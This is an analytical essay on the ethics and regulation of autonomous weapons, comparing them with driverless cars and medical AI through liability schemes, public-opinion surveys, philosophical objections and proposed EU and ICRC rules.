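The European Union's revised product liability directive makes manufacturers pay for deaths and injuries caused by defective products, including software, even if they took reasonable care. Member states have to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove the defect, but a court may presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer still owes nothing if a car kills someone despite being as safe as the public is entitled to expect. It can also usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

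Nyholm describes a proposal by the German philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to make users of driverless cars pay collectively for the deaths those cars cause, through a tax or compulsory insurance. They fear that liability would discourage manufacturers from building cars that save lives. They also consider it unfair to blame an individual user, because all users impose the same risk and only bad luck distinguishes the one whose car kills somebody. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in a similar way, with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against.

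Medicine relies more on fault. In an ordinary malpractice case, a patient has to show that a clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury. A doctor who reasonably follows a good program's wrong advice may not be negligent, so the patient may get nothing unless he can show that the program was defective. The gap therefore affects compensation as well as blame, which makes it in one way worse than on British roads. Doctronic's insurance, which holds the software to a physician's standard, partly closes the gap because the patient can point to a bad decision without having to show that a person was careless. New Zealand's public accident scheme goes further. Since 1974 it has covered accidental injuries regardless of fault, including many caused by medical treatment, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation.

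### When the enemy would have to pay

A compensation scheme for deaths caused by autonomous weapons would first need rules on who can claim. When a soldier is killed in a lawful attack, his family has no legal claim against the other side, whether a person or a machine selected him as the target. Traditional just war theorists think this is right, though McMahan would count some of these killings as wrongs that the law doesn't recognise. A payment scheme also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants somebody to take responsibility for killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

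Civilians harmed by a lawful attack usually have no right to payment. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, gives the example of a platoon that paralyses a local woman while fighting near her home. If the soldiers obeyed the law of war, their state owes her nothing. *Tort Liability in Warfare (2024)* argues that neither theory nor doctrine requires states to be nearly immune from such claims, and that the policy reasons for their immunity are inadequate.

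In 2016 Crootof proposed filling part of this gap with "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is a crime. States would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, so they would have to pay even if nobody had acted recklessly. Crootof prefers this to prosecuting commanders for negligence. The rule of proportionality accepts that some civilians will die, and she argues that if every careless death were a crime, every commander would be a war criminal. States also decide which weapons to buy and can afford to pay.

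She thinks states might accept such a rule because it would let them pay without admitting a crime. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew fired despite data suggesting it was no threat. The United States offered the families money soon afterwards, but did not settle with Iran until 1996, for $61.8 million, and never admitted fault.

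The 2016 proposal would still have treated similar victims differently. If a weapon mistook a bus for a tank, the passengers' families could claim compensation. If it correctly hit a tank and the explosion killed the passengers of a bus behind it, their families could not, provided the attack was proportionate. In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof removed this difference by extending the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (2026), Donilon, Hathaway and Squires also want states to compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations. Their model is an American programme from the Second World War that covers civilian contractors injured by the hazards of war.

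These proposals show that compensating victims without blaming anyone is as coherent in war as on the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's point about luck also applies to war. If two officers launch identical weapons with equal care and one weapon hits a bus, it would be fairer for the army to pay than for that officer to take the blame.

Enforcement carries over to war much less well. A British pedestrian can sue an insurer in a British court, and the company needs the insurance to operate. The family of the student killed in Zaporizhzhia would have to claim from Russia. If the attack was unlawful, Russia already owes reparations, so the obstacle is collecting them. Crootof (2023) notes in *Implementing War Torts* that states now regularly create special bodies for particular crises, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine, but that these help only the populations they cover. Such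 bodies rarely hear claims against the winning side.

Without such a body, victims depend on the attacker's generosity. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, a tiny part of what those wars cost. After US aircraft destroyed the hospital in Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. Such small payments compensate families poorly and give an army little financial reason to buy safer weapons.

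Even generous payments would not make an attack permissible. Crootof cites the legal scholar John Coffee, who wrote that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". Putting a price on accidents makes sense for taxis, because most people want taxis, just with fewer crashes. Someone who thinks an invasion is wrong wants it to stop, even if the invaders pay for the damage.

### Simpson and Müller's condition

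Simpson and Müller doubt that responsibility for every death is what matters. They argue that a bridge must be strong enough for the loads and weather that its builders should plan for, but not for every conceivable flood. If a flood that comes once in 300 years washes it away, the engineers may have done everything they should, in which case nobody is to blame for the deaths. Likewise, a company may sell a malaria drug that it knows will make a few people hallucinate, if regulators have decided that the benefits justify this. The company may owe those patients compensation, but it isn't to blame for their hallucinations.

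They treat autonomous weapons the same way. Regulators would set a required level of reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions the weapon was approved for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone met them, a weapon might still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths.

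They replace Sparrow's requirement with a condition about risk. The weapons must expose the other side's civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They assume combatants have no complaint about being killed.

Simpson and Müller compare two policies to answer the worry that autonomous weapons are unfair because they remove all danger for the attacker's soldiers but only some for foreign civilians. Suppose 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 are expected to die. The first policy cuts the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to one in 100,000 for the other million. Only 11 people are then expected to die, but the million can object that the policy endangers them for the sake of others. The second policy removes the risk for ten million people and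 halves it for the rest, so that ten are expected to die. The gains are unequal, but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy, with the attacker's soldiers in the group whose risk is removed and the civilians in the group whose risk is reduced.

The comparison holds only if the army would otherwise make the same attacks with soldiers, which is as doubtful here as it was for the villagers near the fighting. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that the weapons might make wars too likely, and they present their condition as necessary rather than sufficient. The condition is also hard to check. They point out that one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the malaria drug is as safe as it should be. Similarly, a bereaved family can't tell from one strike whether a weapon meets its standard, and the army that has the records also wants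 to use the weapon. Patients are usually better placed because drug companies don't license their own drugs.

Simpson and Müller are right, against Sparrow, that human armies don't reliably provide someone to answer for wrongful deaths. After the Kunduz strike, which killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If a machine would have spared those 42 people, it would be hard to tell their families that a human crew was preferable because somebody could in principle have stood trial. But if the maker of a malaria drug may owe compensation for harm that is nobody's fault, so may an army whose weapons kill civilians. Simpson and Müller don't make such compensation a condition of using the weapons.

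## How people judge machines in the three domains

Researchers have asked people about both autonomous weapons and driverless cars, and attitudes toward the two differ less than Dombrovszki and others who complain of a double standard assume. Their complaint assumes that people fear the weapons and welcome the cars.

### How far opinion differs

Many people oppose weapons that use AI, but how many depends on the question. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Opinions shifted once people believed that another country was working on them. An earlier poll, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that 22 per cent supported using weapons that select and attack targets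 without human intervention.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A "defense system" that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention had the lowest average rating in every country, but the average was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. An earlier Ipsos survey found that about a fifth of Britons and Italians supported autonomous weapons. Opinion may have softened since then, but the wording may also explain the difference, because Ipsos called the weapons "lethal" and a "defense system" sounds more acceptable.

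Americans have also been wary of driverless cars. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 44 per cent thought their widespread use would be bad for society, 26 per cent thought it would be good, and 63 per cent did not want to ride in one. Americans in the Ipsos poll were split fairly similarly on autonomous weapons, opposing them by 52 per cent to 24. The Pew figures may be out of date, because Waymo has expanded a great deal since then.

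Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, asking each person similar questions about several uses. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). In 2020 average support was 2.41 for autonomous vehicles, 2.37 for autonomous surgery, 2.36 for autonomous cyber defence and 2.03 for autonomous weapons. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so the average respondent leaned slightly against all four. Cyber defence is also a military use, but it scored about a third of a point higher than weapons, so respondents were not simply marking down anything the armed forces do.

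Respondents with more experience of AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. Among those who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42 per cent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with over 60 per cent of those who had. Horowitz and colleagues think people are more comfortable letting a machine drive them once they have let a stranger do so. People who like new technology may also be more likely both to use the apps and to support the cars. If experience does increase support, the gap in support between autonomous cars and weapons should widen as more people ride in driverless taxis, since few civilians will gain similar experience with weapons.

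### The same decision by a person and by a computer

Someone who opposes drone strikes will oppose automated ones too, so a poll about autonomous weapons can't show whether people object to the machine or to what it does. To find out, researchers also have to ask about a person making the same decision.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) compared how people judge human and computer decisions in driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. Each main experiment had about 240 American and Canadian participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half read that a person would make a decision and half that a computer would, and all of them rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5.

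The driving question was about life-and-death decisions in general. In the surgery story, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed, and an operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. In the drone story, the decision-maker fires at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb, misses him and kills four children. The last column of the table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually consider an effect size of 0.8 large.

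| Decision | Person | Computer | Gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The computer got its lowest rating for the drone strike, but the gap between the person's rating and the computer's was larger for driving, so participants minded replacing a driver with a computer more than replacing a colonel. By that measure, any double standard is against cars rather than weapons. The comparison is rough, because participants judging the strike had just read about dead children, while those judging driving had read about no accident. The deaths presumably lowered the colonel's rating as well as the computer's. People are also so used to human drivers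 that they may hardly think of them as making moral decisions.

Bigman and Gray also asked participants how much each decision-maker could think and feel. Participants rated computers' capacity to feel between 1.08 and 1.26 out of 5. Differences in the thinking and feeling ratings accounted statistically for much of the gap in permissibility, though this is only a correlation. When Bigman and Gray gave the surgical computer an emotional voice, participants credited it with slightly more feeling but rated its decision hardly any more permissible (2.43 against 2.29).

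They also described a human colonel who had either a high or a low capacity for feeling. The unfeeling colonel's decision to launch a missile was rated 2.76 out of five, and the feeling colonel's 3.24. People therefore seem to share some of the unease that Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel about the sociopathic soldier, but the difference is only about half a point.

### How much of it is fear of error

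Purves and colleagues intended their objection to hold no matter how accurate machines became. Researchers can test whether ordinary people's opposition also holds by telling them that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf studied how a large sample of Americans judge autonomous weapons, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"* describes. Participants were averse to the weapons at first but shifted towards favouring them when the scenario gave them a lower risk of misidentifying targets. Reminding participants of worries about command responsibility or the indignity of death by machine, which philosophers discuss most, made little difference.

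Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to test whether the American result held in other countries and against enemies other than terrorists. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

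Bigman and Gray's results on error are more mixed. When participants had to choose between a doctor and a computer that both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it. Most participants, then, seemed to treat having a human decide as a pro tanto reason, which the computer's better record outweighed.

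The other 28 per cent stayed with the doctor, even though this meant 20 more failures in every hundred operations. If they believed the figures, they must have thought that having a computer decide was at least a fifth as bad as a failed operation. But they may not have, because people don't always believe what an experimenter tells them about a machine.

In another version, participants rated either the doctor or the computer without seeing the other. Their ratings of the computer were not significantly higher when its success rate was 95 per cent than when it was 75 per cent. A success rate probably means little to people without something to compare it with.

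In a further experiment, 485 people judged a missile strike that killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. They rated both the colonel and the computer more highly than when the strike killed children, but the gap between the two remained. Fear of error could still explain the gap, because one good strike may be luck.

When 100 participants could also choose a doctor advised by a computer, 64 did, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

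### Separating intention, consent and interests

A weapon differs from a taxi in several ways at once, so a low rating for weapons doesn't show which difference people care about.

Jungherr and colleagues asked about lethal and non-lethal uses of software at three levels of automation. Support fell as the software took over more of the decision, and it fell more at the final step to full autonomy when the use was lethal. This is some evidence that people mind automation more when someone means to do harm. However, the six uses differed in other ways. For example, the non-lethal ones included recommending evacuation routes, which almost anyone would like.

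They also asked whether respondents agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed with such statements were less supportive of the fully autonomous weapon (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), but no less supportive of the six uses taken together (−0.02). Belief that AI benefits society predicted support for the weapon much more strongly (0.74). So the moral objection seems real but narrow, and many people apparently judge military AI by what they think of AI in general. Even this objection can't be only about intended harm, since Bigman and Gray found a strong aversion to computers making driving decisions.

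None of these experiments varied consent directly. In Bigman and Gray's surgery story, nobody can reach the child's parents, so the patient, like the children near the drone strike, has not consented. A story in which an adult patient had agreed to let the software decide would be a better test.

There are hints that consent matters. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a study by two German students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories, in which 420 people read about a car that either hits a pedestrian or swerves into a wall. When the pedestrian died, 70 per cent held the car or its driver morally responsible, compared with 34 per cent when the driver died. This may be because the driver had chosen to get in, but a human driver who swerves also sacrifices himself, which is a different reason not to blame him.

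The software received less blame than human drivers (44 per cent against 58). This doesn't show that people see a responsibility gap, because the question was about the car itself, and someone who answered no might have blamed the manufacturer.

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* reports Laakasuo's finding that, in medicine, people may think it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey for the sake of a patient's autonomy. If that holds up, people are less averse to machines that take the patient's side.

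The evidence on opposed interests is also indirect. The gap between person and computer was smaller for surgery, which is meant to help the patient, than for the drone strike, but it was largest for parole and driving. People also do not simply favour weapons that protect them. According to Good Authority, a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that American soldiers and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. Horowitz and colleagues later found no link between military service and support for these weapons.

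A better experiment would describe the same death to everyone and randomly vary five details, making 32 versions of the story: whether the death was part of the plan or a side effect, whether the victim had agreed to the risk, whether the victim stood to gain, whether the error rate was high or low, and whether a person or a machine decided.

A feature such as intention affects people's objection to machines in particular only if it changes the gap between their ratings of a person and a machine. Suppose that, on a scale where higher is better, people rate an unintended killing 3.5 if a person decides and 2.5 if a machine does, and an intended killing 2.5 and 1.5. They think worse of intended killing, but they don't object more to the machine's involvement, because the gap is 1 in both cases. If the machine's rating for the intended killing fell to 1, the gap would grow to 1.5, and intention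 would have strengthened their objection to the machine.

Bigman and Gray calculated that they needed about 105 people in each of two groups to detect a gap of half a standard deviation. Detecting whether a feature changes the gap by that much takes four groups of 210, or 840 people. The same 840 people could be used to test all four features, with about 26 reading each version.

Researchers at Cologne and Harvard have registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, with about 1,500 American adults. It separately varies the kind of decision, such as autonomous weapons or AI judges, and how the machine is governed. The judges are a useful comparison because sending someone to prison, like lethal targeting, deliberately imposes harm on a person who hasn't agreed to it. If people objected more to the weapon, the reason would have to be something other than intended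 harm without consent, such as that the weapon kills.

### What attitudes are evidence of

Public attitudes may themselves matter in law, because under the Martens Clause, people not covered by a treaty remain protected by, among other things, "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has claimed that autonomous weapons revolt the public. Carpenter tested this claim in her 2013 survey and found that a majority of Americans opposed the weapons.

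Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question but told some people that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and opposition fell. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected to treating this as a measure of public conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had wanted to see how far the opposition reached, and that the results show "context matters". Giving people only the arguments in favour shows whether their opposition can shift, but not what they would think after hearing both sides.

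A shift in opinion also doesn't prove that the original objection was shallow. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they care about the weapons' inherent features or their results. But someone with a pro tanto objection, like that of Purves and colleagues, can still accept the weapons if they spare enough civilians. People who become more favourable when a rival country builds such weapons may be reasoning in the same way, treating the threat as a new reason that outweighs the old one.

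Experiments can reveal bias. Someone who rates a computer no higher for a 95 per cent success rate than for a 75 per cent one is ignoring something that matters on any view, so the rating is poor evidence about ethics. But people who change their minds when they learn that a weapon makes fewer mistakes are responding to a good reason.

The results about machines' minds are harder to interpret. Participants are probably right that a computer deciding on surgery feels nothing, and they seem to think this bears on whether it should decide. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and a large majority on one side wouldn't show that the other was wrong. Attitudes that soften with experience are just as ambiguous. Passengers who stop minding driverless cars may have learned that the cars are safe, which crash records can confirm, or they may have got used to something they were right to dislike.

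## Whether the differences follow the line between weapons and civilian machines

Surveys can show how differently people judge weapons and cars, but not whether the difference is justified. Dombrovszki accuses philosophers as well as the public of a double standard. He considers five objections to autonomous weapons and argues that nearly all count just as much against driverless cars or other uses of AI. He doesn't claim to show that the weapons are acceptable.

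### Five objections to autonomous weapons

Two of the five, the responsibility gap and the requirement that whoever kills must act for the right reasons, apply to cars about as well as Dombrovszki says. The other three fit his argument less well.

One objection is that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start. Dombrovszki replies that cannon, steam power and nuclear weapons also gave some armies a sudden advantage, so anyone who accepts the objection should want to stop nearly all new military technology. This reply compares autonomous weapons with other weapons, not with cars. The nearest equivalent on the road is that cheap taxis tempt people to make more trips, which adds some danger but is far less serious than tempting a government to invade its neighbour.

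Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that software could not reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Dombrovszki answers that city traffic is just as confusing, because a car has to cope with roadworks, pedestrians in unexpected places and drivers who all go slightly over the speed limit. He admitted in 2021 that this was speculation and that only experience would show whether either kind of machine saved lives. There is now plenty of experience with self-driving cars, and Waymo's injury record gives people a reason to trust its cars. Nobody yet has such a reason to trust autonomous weapons, so treating the two differently in 2026 need not be a bias, though it would become one if armies produced comparable evidence and critics ignored it.

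He also calls proportionality a computational task, at which machines should beat people. But if a strike is likely to kill two civilians and destroy a radar, a program can easily compare the two only after somebody decides how many civilian lives the radar is worth. Testing the software won't show whether that figure is wrong.

Dombrovszki responds to the worry about malfunctions and hacking by arguing that a faulty weapon in a militarised zone would harm only combatants, while a faulty car might drive into a crowd. This response works only if a soldier's accidental death is easier to accept than a pedestrian's. Perhaps it is, but then people on a battlefield have weaker claims than people in a street, and he says his opponents haven't found a moral difference of this kind.

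### Whether the machine's autonomy adds anything

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that critics describe the weapons incoherently, as machines that really decide to kill but can't be responsible for it. He thinks that either the machine really decides, in which case it can also be responsible, or the decision belongs to the people who designed it and sent it out. Robillard prefers the second description and compares the machine to a social institution in physical form. A tax office, for example, sends out thousands of demands that no minister has read, but nobody thinks the office has taken over the minister's power to decide.

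Robillard's view resolves some puzzles, including one Eggert raises about a robot that pushes a man off a footbridge onto the track to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. If pushing him is wrong partly because of the pusher's attitude, a robot without attitudes might seem free to do what a person may not. On Robillard's view, the robot isn't free to push him, because whoever put it there planned to use the man's body.

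But people who design a weapon decide on a rule, not on each case. The weapon fires at whatever fits a general description, so its user does not choose or even know the specific target, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* points out. Suppose that an engineer sets the firing threshold at 0.91 and the scores are accurate. She has then accepted that about one in eleven of the targets that barely pass will be a mistake. She hasn't decided to kill a particular farmer whose shovel scores 0.92, but she has adopted a policy that will kill people like him. A taxi company also adopts a policy that will kill somebody, so Robillard's argument supports parity on responsibility. It doesn't remove the difference that the weapon has to hit people to work, while the taxis would work better if they never hit anyone.

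Susanne Burri's *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, also from 2018, makes a narrower claim, that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed just because an autonomous weapon made it. She rejects four arguments for the opposite view, which she thinks distracts people from more important problems with the weapons. One clear exception would refute that view. Suppose a gunman is shooting passengers in a railway station, and an automatic gun stops him a second before a guard could have, saving two people. It is hard to see how the absence of a guard's decision made the gun's decision wrong. But a critic who objects only to weapons that hunt soldiers, or to using any autonomous weapon in towns, can agree with Burri about the station.

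MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes much further than either. He argues that sending a robot into battle is ethically little different from sending a soldier, or from putting a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case we appoint an agent we don't directly control, and we have long used law and morality to regulate such agents. He says a robot needs only enough moral competence for its own job, just as a detective can gather evidence without knowing how to choose a jury. Like Arkin, MacIntosh stresses that machines are free of human failings such as tiredness, and he concludes that anyone who believes in the rule of law should want to automate as much of it as possible.

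He adds that the supposedly higher skills are easier to automate. Software can suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms more easily than it can detect that a patient is in pain, and a mechanical general might be easier to build than a mechanical soldier. He imagines a program called "WebGeneral" that asks a platoon leader about the risks to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target, then authorises or refuses the mission. But the platoon leader still has to tell it how important the target is.

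MacIntosh also suggests that a machine could do a judge's work. Since a legal question often has several defensible answers, the machine could pick one at random and then find arguments for it in past cases. That might be good enough for a dispute over a garden fence. In war it would be disastrous, because if one defensible view is that the target is a civilian, the law of war doesn't let an attacker choose at random. MacIntosh proposes the method for courts rather than for targeting, but it shows how much a method's suitability can depend on what is at stake.

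MacIntosh's best military example is a civil war in which outsiders want to help one side but fear that it will use their weapons for revenge. They might instead send autonomous weapons they had programmed themselves, to interrupt the cycle of killing. Such machines could well behave better than the local army. But a driver who gets an automatic parking fine can appeal and can vote for another council, whereas the people facing these weapons would live under rules written by foreigners. MacIntosh grants that it is irresponsible to give a robot tasks beyond its abilities, and that a machine that obeyed every law blindly would not fully understand law. His comparison explains why it need not be wrong to appoint a machine as one's agent. The four features bear on the further question of whether that agent may do a particular thing to a particular person.

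### Eight cases

The table below applies the features to eight cases, each from the point of view of one person at risk. "Gains" means using the machine is in that person's interest, judged before the outcome is known. "Deceived" means somebody has a reason to mislead the sensors and often tries to.

| Machine and person at risk | Harm intended? | Consented? | Gains? | Deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
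| Ship's anti-missile gun: sailor on a friendly ship nearby | No | Partly | Usually | Yes |
| Weapon that attacks tanks: enemy crew | Yes, on McMahan's test | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Weapon that attacks people: enemy soldier | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Driverless car: passenger | No | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Driverless car: pedestrian | No | No | Usually | Rarely |
| Cancer screening: woman screened | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever |
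| Compulsory psychiatric treatment: patient | Sometimes | No | Supposedly | Sometimes |
| Armed police robot: suspect | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No column separates the weapons from the civilian machines. The ship's gun is a weapon, but it fires at missiles, which have no crew, and nobody means it to hurt anyone. Dombrovszki mentions Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, as a system that can do the whole job by itself while a person watches and can veto it. He reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons without such a supervisor, but Phalanx in its automatic mode still selects and attacks targets from sensor data. A sailor on the next ship is in much the same position as a pedestrian near an automated taxi, because the machine makes each of them safer on the whole but may hit them by accident.

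In February 1991, Iraq fired missiles at the American battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. The *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri* with several rounds, though nobody was killed. The chaff was meant to deceive the Iraqi missiles, so a weapon on a battlefield can be misled by its own side's decoys. If the same gun fired at an aircraft with a pilot in it, it would move to the row for weapons that attack tanks.

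Consent does not follow the line between weapons and civilian machines either. Automated taxis endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. If enlisting counts as consent at all, someone who thinks autonomous weapons are wrong because their targets have not consented should worry more about these taxis than about an autonomous attack on a professional army.

Compulsory psychiatric treatment is a civilian activity that can resemble targeting. Suppose software decides which detained patients must have an injection. Whether the staff intend harm depends on why they give the drug. If they give it to relieve delusions and it also makes patients drowsy, the drowsiness is a side effect, because they would give the drug just as readily if it didn't cause drowsiness. If they mainly want a quiet ward, they intend the drowsiness and might not give a drug that left patients alert.

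The patient may also try to fool the system, for example by telling it that the voices have stopped or by hiding a pill under his tongue. Sick people seldom want medical software to fail, but this patient does, even if the treatment would help him. The treatment may not be for his benefit, either. English law allows detention to protect other people as well as for the patient's own health or safety. If a drug sedates a man for other people's sake, against his will and despite his attempts to avoid it, his case has every feature that people use to set weapons apart, though he will live and can appeal to a tribunal.

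Judged by the four features alone, the suspect facing an armed police robot is worse off than the enemy soldier, because he has not even arguably consented. In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. A person controlled that robot, but an autonomous version would belong in this row. Yet killing that gunman seems much easier to justify than killing a conscript who is defending his country. The gunman was liable to be stopped by force because of what he had done, and the conscript arguably isn't. The four features don't include liability, so a machine can have all of them and still attack someone who has no complaint.

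### Features in combination

Each of the four features can be found somewhere in civilian life, but this doesn't show that any ordinary civilian machine has all of them. Firefighters enter houses uninvited and removal men carry off furniture, but burglary, which involves both, differs from either job. In the table, only the armed police robot has all four features as plainly as the weapon that attacks people, and it is also a weapon, whoever owns it. Forced sedation comes close only when it is described in the worst terms.

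The importance of each feature also depends on the others, so they don't simply add up. An amputation's intended harm is not objectionable when the patient has agreed to it and stands to gain. Lack of consent matters much less when a defibrillator revives an unconscious man than when someone uses force against a man who gets nothing from it. Deception matters in a different way, by causing mistakes that may kill people who never tried to deceive anyone.

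But the combination has the same limit as intention alone, because the enemy soldier's row would be the same if a rifleman were shooting at him. A critic of the machine still has to explain why these features make it worse to automate the killing.

The line between weapons and civilian machines may matter because of what protects people from each. A patient can refuse a treatment, and a pedestrian can count on the taxi company wanting its cars to miss her. A targeted soldier can't refuse, and the weapon's owner wants it to hit him. Beyond the rules of war, his only protection is the restraint of whoever is attacking him, as when Orwell didn't shoot a man who was holding up his trousers. An army that automates the attack gives up that restraint. This seems to be a real loss, but a small one where the alternative is artillery, because a gun crew ten miles away can't see the people it is firing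 at.

Eggert argues that automated cars and weapons have different aims. If a crash is unavoidable, a car's software should limit total harm and treat everyone's life as equally important, while a weapon should attack only people who are liable to be attacked. She concludes that different principles must govern the two machines, although the same principles govern human drivers and soldiers. She also thinks neither machine should simply follow the rules for the person it replaces. A driver may put her own life first, but a government that regulates cars has to give everybody equal weight, so it may have to stop cars from favouring their owners. A terrified soldier who shoots the wrong man may have an excuse, but a robot can't, so she thinks robots need stricter rules.

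The point about excuses is doubtful, because people need an excuse only when they have done something they shouldn't. The soldier was therefore already bound by the strict rule when he broke it. Different aims don't necessarily require different basic principles. A single principle, that harming someone who isn't liable to be harmed needs a strong enough reason, would require a car to steer around everyone but allow a weapon to attack some people, because hardly anyone crossing a road is liable to be run over.

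For engineers, though, Eggert is right that the rules must differ. A drone running a taxi's crash software, which minimises total harm, would not fire at a soldier who was about to kill one person, because it would count either death as the same harm. But this difference in aims doesn't follow the line between weapons and civilian machines any better than the four features do. An anti-missile gun protecting a city has nearly the same aim as the taxi, to let as few people as possible get hurt. The aims differ when a machine's job is to attack people.

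### Where regulators draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever they do. According to its preamble, national security is the member states' responsibility and international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption is therefore about who should make the rules and doesn't imply that military software needs fewer. The Act also leaves most of the rules for self-driving cars to separate vehicle laws.

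When the line depends on purpose, the same machine can fall on either side of it. If an army lends the police a robot it bought for fighting, the Act begins to apply to the robot, although its sensors, software and gun are the same. Even then the Act may do little, because its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and software that predicts whether someone will reoffend, but not robots that use force.

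The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws its line by target, since it would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, as well as unpredictable ones. In a March 2026 paper, it proposes limiting the rest by type of target and by how long, how widely and on what scale they operate (ICRC, 2026). They could be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

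In the table, the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people separates the soldier from the ship's gun, which seems right, but also from the tank crew, who are killed just as intentionally. The ICRC gives an ethical reason for the ban, to "safeguard humanity", and a legal one, to protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. The legal reason better explains why the ban covers the soldier but not the tank, since a sensor can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell whether a person is a lawful target. The ban therefore follows the risk of misidentification more closely than it follows intention. The ICRC's limit on where these weapons may be used is also very strict. Read literally, it would forbid an automatic anti-missile system over a city, where such a system does the most good, so states would probably want an exception.

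No treaty contains these rules yet. Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries formally proposed negotiations. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

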